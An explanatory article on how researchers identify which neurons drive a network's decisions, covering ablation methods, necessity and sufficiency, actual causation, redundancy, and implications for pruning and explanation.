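# Which neurons drive a neural network's decision, and what the answer means for pruning and explanation

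## Neurons, scores and pathways in a recognition network

A neural network for image recognition takes a picture as a grid of numbers, puts those numbers through millions of multiplications and additions, and returns a score for each label it can give, such as "cat", "dog" or "airliner". Anyone who has the network's file can read all the weights set by training, and a computer can calculate every intermediate result for a given picture in a fraction of a second. Even so, nobody can simply point to a handful of neurons and say that they produced the answer "cat".

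Such a network acquires its behaviour through the adjustment of its weights, up to billions of them in the largest models, rather than from steps written by engineers. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the result a "dense web of connections". Some researchers still hope to read a network as one reads a computer program. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that the weights look like the natural place to start because each one gives the direct effect of one unit on another in every context. But they are hard to read directly, because a single neuron can contribute to several parts of the computation, depending on context. A large effective weight can also be misleading, because it can join two components that never interact on real data.

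### What a neuron computes

A neuron, or unit, is one computing element inside the network. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function, the nonlinearity. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ, bias b and nonlinearity σ, the output is

a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The number a is the neuron's activation on that input. A common nonlinearity is the ReLU, which keeps positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

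The nonlinearity is small, but it causes much of the trouble. For example, a ReLU neuron might have two inputs with weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.3. If the inputs are 2 and 1, the total and the activation are both 0.3, and raising the first input to 3 lifts the activation to 0.8. But if the second input is 2, the total starts at −0.7 and the activation is zero. Raising the first input to 3 then changes nothing, because the total is still negative. How much the first input matters therefore depends on the second, so no single number for the first input can express it.

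Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. The layers between the pixels and the final scores are called hidden layers. In image networks, most hidden layers are convolutional. A filter (or channel) in such a layer is a small grid of weights that slides across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position, producing a map of where its pattern occurs. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) treat the filter as the network's basic unit in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, as does most work on image models. Researchers who need one number per filter can take the map's highest value or sum its values over all positions.

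"Neuron" usually means a whole unit, such as a filter. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) explicitly use it to mean a single weight, one of the many connections that make up a filter. The difference matters when comparing results, because setting one weight to zero is a far smaller intervention than silencing a filter.

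The last layer of the network computes a class score, or logit, for every possible answer, and the network picks the answer with the highest score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Researchers who study neurons' responsibility for a decision often work with the score before the softmax, since the probability of "cat" can fall merely because the score for "lynx" has gone up.

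In many networks, each class score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations. The largest terms in the sum for "cat" identify the neurons in that layer that contribute most to the score, but not the earlier neurons behind them. Each activation is computed from the layer before through a nonlinearity, and so on back to the pixels. An early neuron affects the cat score through every route that leads from it through the later layers, and three successive layers of 512 filters already contain 512³ routes, about 134 million. A circuit, or pathway, is a subset of neurons and connections proposed as the part that carries out a particular behaviour. Because many routes contribute at once, the investigator has to decide how large a contribution must be to count.

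### Neurons in language models

Much of the recent evidence about neurons comes from language models, which use an architecture called the transformer that arranges neurons a little differently. A transformer predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). At each token position it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a running sum of the outputs of all components so far. Every layer adds to it the output of an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of an MLP block (multilayer perceptron, also called a "feedforward network"). The neurons studied are in the middle of the MLP blocks, which typically hold two-thirds of a model's parameters (Knittel and Pfister, 2026, *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*).

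An MLP neuron reads the running sum much as an image neuron reads its inputs, through a weighted sum and a nonlinearity. What comes next is peculiar to the transformer. Each neuron owns one output vector, a list of numbers as long as the residual stream, and the block adds that vector to the stream after multiplying it by the neuron's activation. With uᵢ for the output vector of neuron i and aᵢ for its activation, the block as a whole adds

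a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Training fixes the vectors, so only the activations change from one input to the next. In many newer models, the activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which first passes through the nonlinearity and serves as a gate. The activation can therefore be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.

This arrangement makes a neuron's direct effect on the answer fairly easy to compute. A transformer scores each word by multiplying the final state of the stream with a vector for that word, entry by entry, and adding up the results. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) applies the same calculation to a neuron's output vector to find which words' scores the neuron raises or lowers when it is active. One vector in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, raises the scores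 of "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Human annotators could connect 37% of the top-scoring words of GPT-2's vectors with some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors.

But the direct effect is only part of a neuron's influence. Every later layer also takes the running sum as input, so its output can depend on what the neuron added. The version of GPT-2 that the annotators examined has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, nearly 37,000 in all, and most of them add to the stream before at least one later layer uses it. Knittel and Pfister note that later behaviour is hard to trace back to individual neurons because all these outputs are added together in the same stream.

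### Training

The weights begin as random numbers. During training, a program shows the network an example with a known answer and computes the loss, a number that is large when the output is wrong. It then works out the gradient of the loss, which gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Each weight w moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss L:

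w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is the step size. Repeating this over millions of examples is gradient descent, and the procedure for computing all the gradients at once, working backwards from the output, is backpropagation.

The loss measures how far the output is from correct, not which neurons produce it. If one neuron with outgoing weight 4 supplies the evidence for whiskers, replacing it with two copies, each with outgoing weight 2, leaves every output and therefore the loss unchanged. Extra terms, such as a penalty on large weights, may favour one arrangement over another, but they do not reserve any neuron for whiskers. The gradient gives the direction in which a weight should move to reduce the error. It does not measure how much a neuron contributed to an answer from the finished network, although people sometimes describe backpropagation as "assigning credit".

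Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) observe in *Gradient Routing* that developers train networks mainly on inputs and outputs, "without regard for their internal mechanisms". Their method selectively blocks the gradient so that chosen examples can update only chosen parts of the network. In one experiment, they trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct the images from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the top half of this code and 5 to 9 to the bottom half, and added a penalty that encouraged the halves to specialise. A separate decoder that received only the bottom half could redraw 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The division did not come from the data alone, since a similar network trained in the ordinary way on one set of five digits produced codes that could also be used to reconstruct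 the other five.

### Pixels, responses and responsibility

People who ask why a network answered "cat" may be asking about the picture or about the network. Input attribution addresses the picture by giving every pixel a relevance score. The resulting heatmap, or saliency map, highlights the regions that, according to *AGOP as Explanation* (2026), "drove the model's decision". *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives the example of a heatmap that highlights a cat's ears, leading the viewer to conclude that the ears mattered most. Such a map can be right about the ears without showing which neurons turned them into a high score for "cat".

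Neuron attribution measures how much each internal neuron contributed to one output on one input. Leavitt and Morcos endorse the requirement that a saliency method should give identical results for two networks that behave identically, whatever their internal construction. Neuron attribution cannot meet that requirement and should not be held to it, because it describes the internal construction, and two networks that give the same output for every picture can use different neurons to produce it.

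What a neuron responds to is a separate question. Researchers study it by collecting the images that activate a neuron most strongly, or by generating an image that does so. Bau and colleagues examined a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and found a filter that responds to aeroplanes, although no training label named that object. In a separate dataset, a threshold on the filter's peak activation distinguished two classes of aeroplane from all other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy. This is good evidence of what the filter responds to, but on its own it is no evidence that the network needs the filter for anything. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises this objection to matching units with concepts, since a match does not reveal whether removing the unit would affect the network.

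What a neuron responds to can differ greatly from what it contributes to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" when the model is asked about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is asked about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. Descriptions of neurons have become much better, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, could use them to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, as against random text. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, even argues that most neurons have one main job, contrary to the older view that many respond to unrelated things. But even a perfect description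 of when a neuron fires would not show whether it affected a particular output.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, scored 5,484 filters in an image network by their influence on the output and reported that 5 to 10 of them accounted for the classification of any one picture. When they silenced the top-scoring filters one after another, 10 or fewer were enough to change the answer for 97 of 100 pictures. With a rival score, silencing the top 10 changed the answer for only 5 pictures. Both scores are meant to measure influence on the output, so a high rank does not guarantee that a filter is responsible for the answer.

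### Ablation, repair and pruning

Ablation means silencing a neuron to see what changes. *A Multi-Purpose Shallow Convolutional Neural Network for Chart Images* notes that the term comes from medicine, where it refers to removing part of the brain to study the effect. In a network, the experimenter overwrites an activation with zero, the neuron's average, or its value on some other input, and leaves the weights unchanged. Zero is the simplest choice, but Arora and colleagues caution that it may put the network into a state that real inputs never produce, and their main tests use the average.

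Bau and colleagues silenced filters in the last convolutional layer of their scene network by setting their outputs to zero, without retraining the network. Silencing 4 of the 512 filters, which respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0% (guessing would give 50%). Silencing the 20 most important filters for ski resorts cut it to 53.5%, but reduced accuracy over all 365 scene types only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

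Ablating every neuron in turn takes one run of the network per neuron. The gradient is a faster substitute. The calculation used in training can also give the rate at which a class score changes with each activation, for all neurons in a single backward pass. However, a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, whereas ablation makes a large one, so the two methods would often give different results for the two-input neuron above.

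Researchers want to know which neurons drive a network's decision partly so that they can explain its behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a growing need at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to trace unwanted behaviour to its root cause, and such investigations often depend on knowing which factors drove a model's decisions. Some recent tools also base written explanations on neuron scores. The method in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) selects the neurons with the highest scores for the predicted class and puts what they encode into words, so a wrong selection would produce a fluent description of the wrong neurons.

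Identifying the neurons behind a model's errors can also help repair it. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) studied a network that classified faces by gender and performed poorly on Black women. They found the filters that contributed most to the disparity and silenced them. Accuracy on Black women's faces rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, with little loss on the original data and no retraining. For repair, the list of filters doesn't have to be the only possible one, as long as silencing them works.

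Others want a smaller or faster network, so they use pruning, which permanently removes weights, neurons or larger parts. Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights, while structured pruning deletes whole filters or neurons, which suits ordinary hardware better. Unlike in an ablation test, the network is often retrained afterwards, so the remaining parts can compensate for the loss. The standard shortcut is to delete whatever has the smallest weights, assuming that large weights are the important ones. Chen and colleagues tested this assumption for individual weights by removing them one at a time and measuring the loss of accuracy. At most about a quarter of the largest 10% of weights were also among the 10% whose removal did the most damage, compared with about a tenth if the two rankings were unrelated.

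## What it means for a neuron to drive a decision

Silencing a neuron and measuring the loss looks like a direct way to find out whether it drove a decision, but the results are puzzling even in a network with only three neurons. Suppose neurons a and b both output 1 on every picture of a cat and 0 on every other picture, while neuron c outputs 1 on every picture, whatever it shows. From these the network computes a cat score,

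s = 2·min(a + b, 1) + c

and it answers "cat" when s is greater than 1.5. The expression min(a + b, 1) stands for the smaller of a + b and 1, so once one of the two cat neurons has fired, the other adds nothing. A real network could compute it with one extra ReLU neuron, because it equals 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b).

On a picture of a cat, all three neurons are active and s is 3. On a picture of anything else, only c is active and s is 1, so the network is always right. The table shows how setting each possible group of neurons to zero affects the network on a picture of a cat.

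| Neurons set to zero | Cat score s | Loss of score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 0 | cat |
| a | 3 | 0 | cat |
| b | 3 | 0 | cat |
| c | 2 | 1 | cat |
| a and b | 1 | 2 | not cat |
| a and c | 2 | 1 | cat |
| b and c | 2 | 1 | cat |
| a, b and c | 0 | 3 | not cat |

### Necessity, sufficiency and size

A set of neurons is necessary if ablating it changes the decision. No single neuron in this network is necessary, because the score stays at 2 or more when any one of them is ablated. The smallest necessary set is a and b together. A set is sufficient if it preserves the decision when the other neurons under test are ablated. Neurons a and b are each sufficient alone (s = 2), even though neither is necessary. Neuron c is not sufficient alone (s = 1).

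A set is necessary exactly when the neurons outside it are not sufficient, as long as the experimenter replaces activations in the same way in both tests. For example, the pair a and b is necessary because c alone is not sufficient.

If we measure the size of each neuron's contribution by ablating it alone, c ranks first, with a loss of 1 compared with 0 for a and b. Yet c outputs the same number for a cat and for a lorry, so it cannot help to tell them apart. The individual losses total 1, but silencing all three neurons together causes a loss of 3. The other 2 is due to a and b jointly, so ablating one neuron at a time doesn't reveal it.

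The three questions can have three different answers in a real model. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a language model with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 and treated each MLP neuron and each channel of an attention block as one component. For a single prediction, 53 components supplied 90% of the net score, removing 13 was enough to change the answer, and 8 could produce the answer with every other component at that position set to zero. Eight random components, tested the same way, did not produce the answer for any of 115 predictions.

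In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on thousands of groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They tested necessity by setting a group to zero, and sufficiency by keeping the group and setting the other neurons in the same layers to zero. They measured the change in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". Removing all six gave a median divergence of 4.99. The six layers contain 86,016 neurons, and keeping only those six plus four that are influential on many kinds of text gave a median of 0.053. Removing any one of the six had almost no effect, much as with a and b.

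Shilov and colleagues added a third test, in which they set nearly all the neurons in the chosen layers to zero, including the group, and required the prediction to change. Without this test, a group could pass as sufficient merely because the rest of the network produced the prediction. In the three-neuron network, if an experimenter tests only a and c and leaves b running, the answer stays the same when both a and c are set to zero, so even the empty set counts as "sufficient". A claim of sufficiency therefore has to specify which neurons were ablated.

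Besides removing neurons by ablation, researchers can copy an activation from a run on a cat into a run on a lorry. Copying in the cat value of either a or b raises s from 1 to 3, and the network answers "cat". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this denoising, and call copying from the lorry into the cat noising. They stress that the two methods can identify different neurons. When either of two neurons is enough, as in a logical OR gate, denoising them one at a time finds both and noising finds neither. When the network needs both, as in an AND gate, noising finds both and denoising finds neither.

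*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third arrangement, the ADDER gate, in which each neuron contributes a separate amount. Either direction can find these neurons. Neuron c contributes to the cat score in this way, but neither direction finds it here because its value is the same on the lorry as on the cat.

Denoising can also expose an incomplete explanation that ordinary inputs never would. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of two internal nodes that each copy the input and feed an OR gate. An explanation that includes only one of the nodes predicts every ordinary output correctly, but it fails when someone switches on the other node by hand. An explanation of the cat network that mentioned only b would fail in the same way if someone switched a on when the input was a lorry.

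### Two causes that are each enough

Lawyers and philosophers knew the problem of a and b long before neural networks existed. The standard legal test of causation is the "but for" test: A caused B if, but for A, B would not have happened. Ablating one neuron at a time applies this test to a network. The test fails under overdetermination, when an outcome has several causes that are each sufficient. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this with a stock example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so by the test neither throw caused it to shatter.

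Mueller argues that single ablations will systematically miss such causes in neural networks, for instance when two neurons feed a third whose output levels off, as min(a + b, 1) does. When Mueller wrote, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and he noted that causes there more often add up, so each has a measurable effect. The six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found are close to an example of simultaneous overdetermination.

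The best-known attempt to repair the "but for" test is the Halpern–Pearl definition of an actual cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares its three versions. All three describe a situation by variables and equations, and require that the cause and the effect both occurred and that the cause contains nothing superfluous. They differ in how they apply the "but for" test.

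The original 2001 version and the updated 2005 version allow the test to set other variables to values they did not actually take. As a safeguard, the effect must still occur under those settings when the supposed cause keeps its actual value. To test neuron a, we set b to 0. The network then answers "cat" with a (s = 3) but not without it (s = 1). Neuron a is therefore a cause of the answer, and so is b by the same argument.

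The modified version of 2015 is stricter because it allows other variables to be frozen only at the values they actually had. Neuron b was actually 1, and with b frozen at 1, removing a changes nothing. So neither a nor b is a cause on its own, but the two together are a cause, and each is "part of a cause". Halpern reaches the same verdict about a forest fire when lightning and a dropped match would each have been enough to start it. He sees it as an advantage that this version distinguishes such a fire from one that needed both, where the lightning and the match are each a cause under every version. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) goes through Halpern's examples and finds that, if parts of causes count as causes, the updated and modified versions disagree on only three.

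If a and b can only be 0 or 1, no version counts c as a cause of the answer, because c does not change the answer under any combination of those values. But activations in real networks vary continuously. If the imagined situation can set a to 0.5 and b to 0, then s is 2 with c and 1 without it, and the two older versions count c as a cause too. The modified version still excludes c, because a and b never had those values. This is a good reason to prefer the modified version for neurons, since it is easy to imagine activations that no picture would produce.

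Later work ties causes more closely to sufficient sets. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes one approach, in which a cause is a necessary element of a set that suffices for the outcome. Neurons a and b both qualify, because each forms a sufficient set on its own, and removing it leaves a set that isn't sufficient. Neuron c doesn't qualify, because any sufficient set that includes it remains sufficient without it.

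Some causes are also more responsible than others. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) gives the usual formula for the responsibility of a cause, 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other things one must change before the cause passes the "but for" test. Neuron a passes the test only after one switches off b, so k is 1 and the responsibility of a is 1/2. Neuron b also has responsibility 1/2, and c has 0 because it is not a cause. Single ablation ranks the three neurons in the opposite order.

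Frozen variables matter more in cases philosophers call preemption, where one cause acts before the other can. If Suzy's rock reaches the bottle first, Billy's never hits it. The modified definition lets us hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock doesn't hit. The bottle would then survive without Suzy's throw, so her throw is the cause. The frozen variable is called a witness.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) applies witnesses to GPT-2's attention heads (the units that make up an attention block) in a task where the model must supply the right name. The main heads normally do this, and backup heads take over when the main heads fail. Without witnesses, the backups appeared more important than the main heads, scoring 0.74 to 0.14. Pinning later components at their normal values kept those components from compensating, and the main heads then scored higher, 1.16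 to 0.60. Pinning does not help with a and b, because neither prevents the other from firing, and b at its normal value already supplies everything that a would.

### What takes the neuron's place

Setting c to zero changes the result by 1, while replacing it with its average changes nothing, because its average is 1. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls these zero ablation and mean ablation. Resample ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on another input drawn at random, which for c is again 1.

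Only zero ablation affects neuron c. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting an activation into its average and its deviation from that average on a given input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation, which is zero for neuron c.

So whether c contributed depends on what we compare the cat with. It helps explain why the score is 3 rather than 2, but not why the network answered "cat" for this picture and not for a lorry. Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar example from language. A model completes "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Germany" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" with "America". Swapping activations between the two prompts will reveal the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not the ones that make the answer a country, because those components do the same thing for both prompts.

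Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a group of neurons that behave like c. The small language model Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. For each question, Yavuz selected the 12 neurons that mattered most under zero ablation and measured the margin, the score of the correct option minus that of the wrong one. Setting the 12 neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons left it unchanged. The neurons' individual effects added up to almost exactly the effect of the group. Zeroing the group cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions, and the same neuron had the largest effect on every question.

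When Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with those from other capital questions, or with their average, the margin hardly moved. The activations were nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of only 0.12 between questions. The model does rely on the signal, but there is no evidence that the signal is specific to Paris or Stockholm. The comparison with random neurons could not have revealed this, and c would pass it too, yet by the usual standards it would be good evidence that the group helps the model recall capitals.

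Replacing a unit's output with its value on another input can also do more harm than setting it to zero. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) compared the two methods on whole attention and MLP blocks, which are much larger units than neurons. In GPT-2, giving the first MLP block its output from a different factual prompt produced a mean squared change in the margin 2.3 times as large as zeroing it did. After one such swap, the correct completion of "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" fell from first place to 95th. Zero ablation ranked the block only ninth of 24. The same can happen with a neuron that outputs 1 on cats and −1 on lorries and adds its output to the cat score. Zeroing it on a cat lowers the cat score by 1, but giving it the value from a lorry lowers the score by 2.

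Li and Janson trace such differences to two effects of replacing a component's value. The replacement deletes information about the input, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. To minimize spoofing, they use the constant that does the least damage on average. In GPT-2, on a task of completing sentences with the right name, replacing the typical component this way did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, most of the damage recorded with the common methods comes from the replacement value rather than the loss of information.

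The average is not a neutral replacement value either, because it depends on which pictures are in the reference set. Suppose half of them show cats. The averages of a and b are then 0.5 each, which sum to 1. Replacing both neurons with their averages leaves the cat score at 3, so they appear unnecessary even though they carry all the information about cats. The same replacement also gives a lorry a cat score of 3, so the network calls everything a cat. If only one picture in ten shows a cat, the averages are 0.1, the score on a cat drops to 1.4, and the answer changes. The pair is necessary under mean ablation only if cats make up no more than an eighth of the reference set.

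The right method depends on the question. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation to test what happens when a group of heads is turned off completely. To explain why a network chose one answer over another, values from an input that received the other answer are more relevant.

### The score and the decision

A cat score of 3 is one thing to explain and the answer "cat" is another. Removing c lowers the score by a third and does not affect the answer. In Yavuz's experiment, too, the 27% loss concerned only the score. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, and none of them cut the margin by even half, so none could have changed the answer. (In a second experiment, on two-step questions, small groups of neurons did change it.)

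Whether a neuron is necessary or sufficient can depend as much on the margin between the network's score and its decision threshold as on the neurons themselves. Suppose the cat network needed a score above 2.5 instead of 1.5. It would still give the right answer for every picture, since cats score 3 and everything else scores 1, and every loss in the table would be the same. But removing c would lower a cat's score to 2 and change the answer, so c would be the only necessary neuron. Neuron a would no longer be sufficient without c. Two networks that compute identical scores and agree on every picture can therefore have different necessary neurons.

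For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda advise against all-or-nothing measures such as accuracy when searching for the components that matter. When many components contribute, such a measure can register only the one that happens to push the score over the threshold. Probabilities have a milder form of the same problem, because adding 2 to a class score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between the scores of two answers, and consider accuracy more suitable for confirming a finished explanation. Even with a graded score, Mueller points out, researchers usually set a cut-off afterwards and discard the components below it, which turns the graded result back into a list of causes and non-causes.

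### One picture and many

Halpern distinguishes general causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about a particular event, such as what caused David's cancer last year. The same distinction applies to neurons, whose average effect over many inputs can be a poor guide to their effect on one input. Suppose one picture in ten shows a cat. Removing c lowers the cat score by 1 on every picture, so its average effect is 1. Removing a and b lowers the score by 2 on cat pictures and doesn't change it on others, so their average effect is 0.2. By this measure c is five times as important as the pair, but removing c changes no answers, while removing the pair makes the network miss every cat. Accuracy is also an average, and removing the pair lowers it only from 100% to 90%, because the answers on the other pictures don't depend on a or b.

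In language models, the neurons that matter can differ greatly between inputs for the same task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) scored the neurons of five models on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, with 1,000 examples of each. They kept the top 10% of neurons for each example, then looked for neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples. These made up only about 4% of the neurons kept for a typical example, and almost none recurred in 85% of the examples. Whole attention heads and MLP blocks were far more consistent, with recurring ones making up 78% to 89% of those kept for a typical example.

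Some of the inconsistency may come from the scoring, since Li and Subramani's two methods often picked different neurons for the same task. Still, for most tasks, setting the recurring neurons to zero reduced accuracy more than zeroing an equal number of random neurons. The recurring neurons matter for addition in general, but they leave out about 96% of the neurons that scored highly on any particular sum.

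## Redundancy: why removing one neuron often changes nothing

Ablating neuron a or neuron b alone changes nothing in the cat network, because they are exact copies. Trained networks probably contain few exact copies. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) doubt that gradient descent would favour perfectly redundant parts, though they expect more overlap within a single narrow task. But removing a neuron that has no copy can also have little effect, because many weak neurons can each add a little to the same answer, and later layers can make up for the loss of an earlier component.

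### Deleting neurons from image networks

The best-known early study of the question came from DeepMind. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated units in three image networks, the largest of which had 50 layers and classified photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. They set each unit's activation to zero and measured how much the network's performance fell. They also computed the unit's class selectivity,

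(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is its average activation on the class that activates it most and μ₂ its average on all the other classes. The index is 1 for a unit that is active for only one class and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all of them.

Researchers had paid most attention to highly selective units, such as "cat neurons", because they are the easiest to interpret. But a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage removing it did. The correlation between the two was only 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits. In a network for small colour photographs it was −0.428, so the selective units seemed to matter less than the others, although this came mostly from the early layers. Morcos and Barrett (2018) explained to general readers in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* that cat neurons are no more important than "confusing" neurons, which respond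 to a seemingly random mix of pictures.

Redundancy alone could produce such a result. In the cat network, a and b have a selectivity of 1 and c has a selectivity of 0, yet c ranks first when we ablate the neurons one at a time. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that redundancy can make single-unit ablation misleading, and suggests that reliance on it may explain why studies of selectivity disagree. Leavitt and Morcos describe an experiment that avoids the problem by penalising selectivity during training. The networks did not need selective units, and in some cases learning them made performance worse. This is better evidence that networks can do without cat neurons, but it doesn't show whether a network that has them uses them.

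The DeepMind study also compared networks that had learned general patterns with networks that had memorised their training pictures. To force memorisation, Morcos and colleagues shuffled some or all of the training labels, which left no pattern to learn. When they ablated more and more units in random order, the memorising networks lost accuracy sooner. Similarly, among 200 networks with the same structure and the same correctly labelled data, the five that did best on new pictures withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising uses up more of a network's capacity, so a random ablation is more likely to hit something the network needs. If so, single ablations will tend to have little effect on a network that works well.

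Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that the DeepMind study had hidden the most interesting effects by averaging across classes. They worked with AlexNet, an older image network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so the overall figure barely reflects it. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest drop was 50 points.

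The worst of 365 results will look bad for almost any change to a network, so these figures need a comparison. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on random mixtures of the units' activations, and removing a mixture did less harm to its worst-affected class than removing a real unit did. They also confirmed the DeepMind result for overall accuracy. Removing selective units did less damage on average than removing others, but more damage to a single class. Both studies can therefore be right, because a unit that has little effect on average may still be important for recognizing bedrooms. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that some units were important for most classes, others for specific classes and some for none.

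Even for one class, the information is usually spread across several units. When Zhou and colleagues removed a class's most important units one at a time, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five units and by more than 40 after ten. Removing randomly chosen units made a negligible difference.

### Groups of neurons that share a job

The largest search for such groups is the study by Shilov and colleagues, whose six neurons for the word "an" appeared in the previous section. They began with ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each prompt, they multiplied every MLP neuron's activation in Llama 3.1 8B by its gradient to estimate how strongly the neuron influenced the most likely next word, and kept the top five neurons in each layer. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies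 would predict, and used a standard graph-clustering algorithm to divide the graph into thousands of groups, which they call communities.

A further ten million prompts served to test the groups. The tests compare the model's predictions before and after ablation using the KL divergence,

D = Σ p(w) · ln( p(w) / q(w) )

where p(w) is the original probability of word w, q(w) is its probability after the ablation, and the sum runs over all words. If the model was originally certain of one word, the formula reduces to −ln q for that word. A divergence of 0.2 then means that the word still has a probability of 82%, and a divergence of 0.7 means that it has dropped to 50%. Real predictions include many words, so these conversions are only a guide.

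The three tests described in the previous section apply to a given prompt and a chosen set of layers. A group of neurons passes if removing it changes the prediction by at least 0.7, keeping it while ablating the other MLP neurons in those layers changes the prediction by at most 0.2, and ablating all the MLP neurons in those layers changes it by at least 0.7. Whenever Shilov and colleagues ablated the neurons outside the group, they spared a few "always on" neurons, which are among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts.

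The model completes "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", but without the six "an" neurons it ranks "crucial" higher. The medians given earlier, 4.99 without the group and 0.053 with little else in its layers, come from 8,000 prompts that end in "an". Shilov and colleagues sampled these prompts regardless of whether the group had passed the tests on them. If the model had been certain of one word, 4.99 would mean that the word's probability fell to 0.7%. The group was not needed on a few prompts, such as "to give you an", where the familiar phrase already makes "example" likely.

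To see how the six neurons contribute, alone and in combination, Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets on 100 prompts. For each subset, they ablated all the other neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones. The table lists some of the results, with each neuron named by its layer.

| Members kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| all six | 0.06 |
| any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
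| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 14 only | 0.68 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| none | 4.56 |

Neuron 14 is clearly the strongest single neuron, and alone it reduces the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. But removing it from the full group has almost no effect, because the others compensate, and neurons 5 and 12 together do better than 14 alone. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". The votes here have unequal weight, unlike those of a and b in the cat network.

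By contrast, in a group of seven neurons that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Differences in effect between neurons may therefore reflect how much backup each has, as well as how much each contributes.

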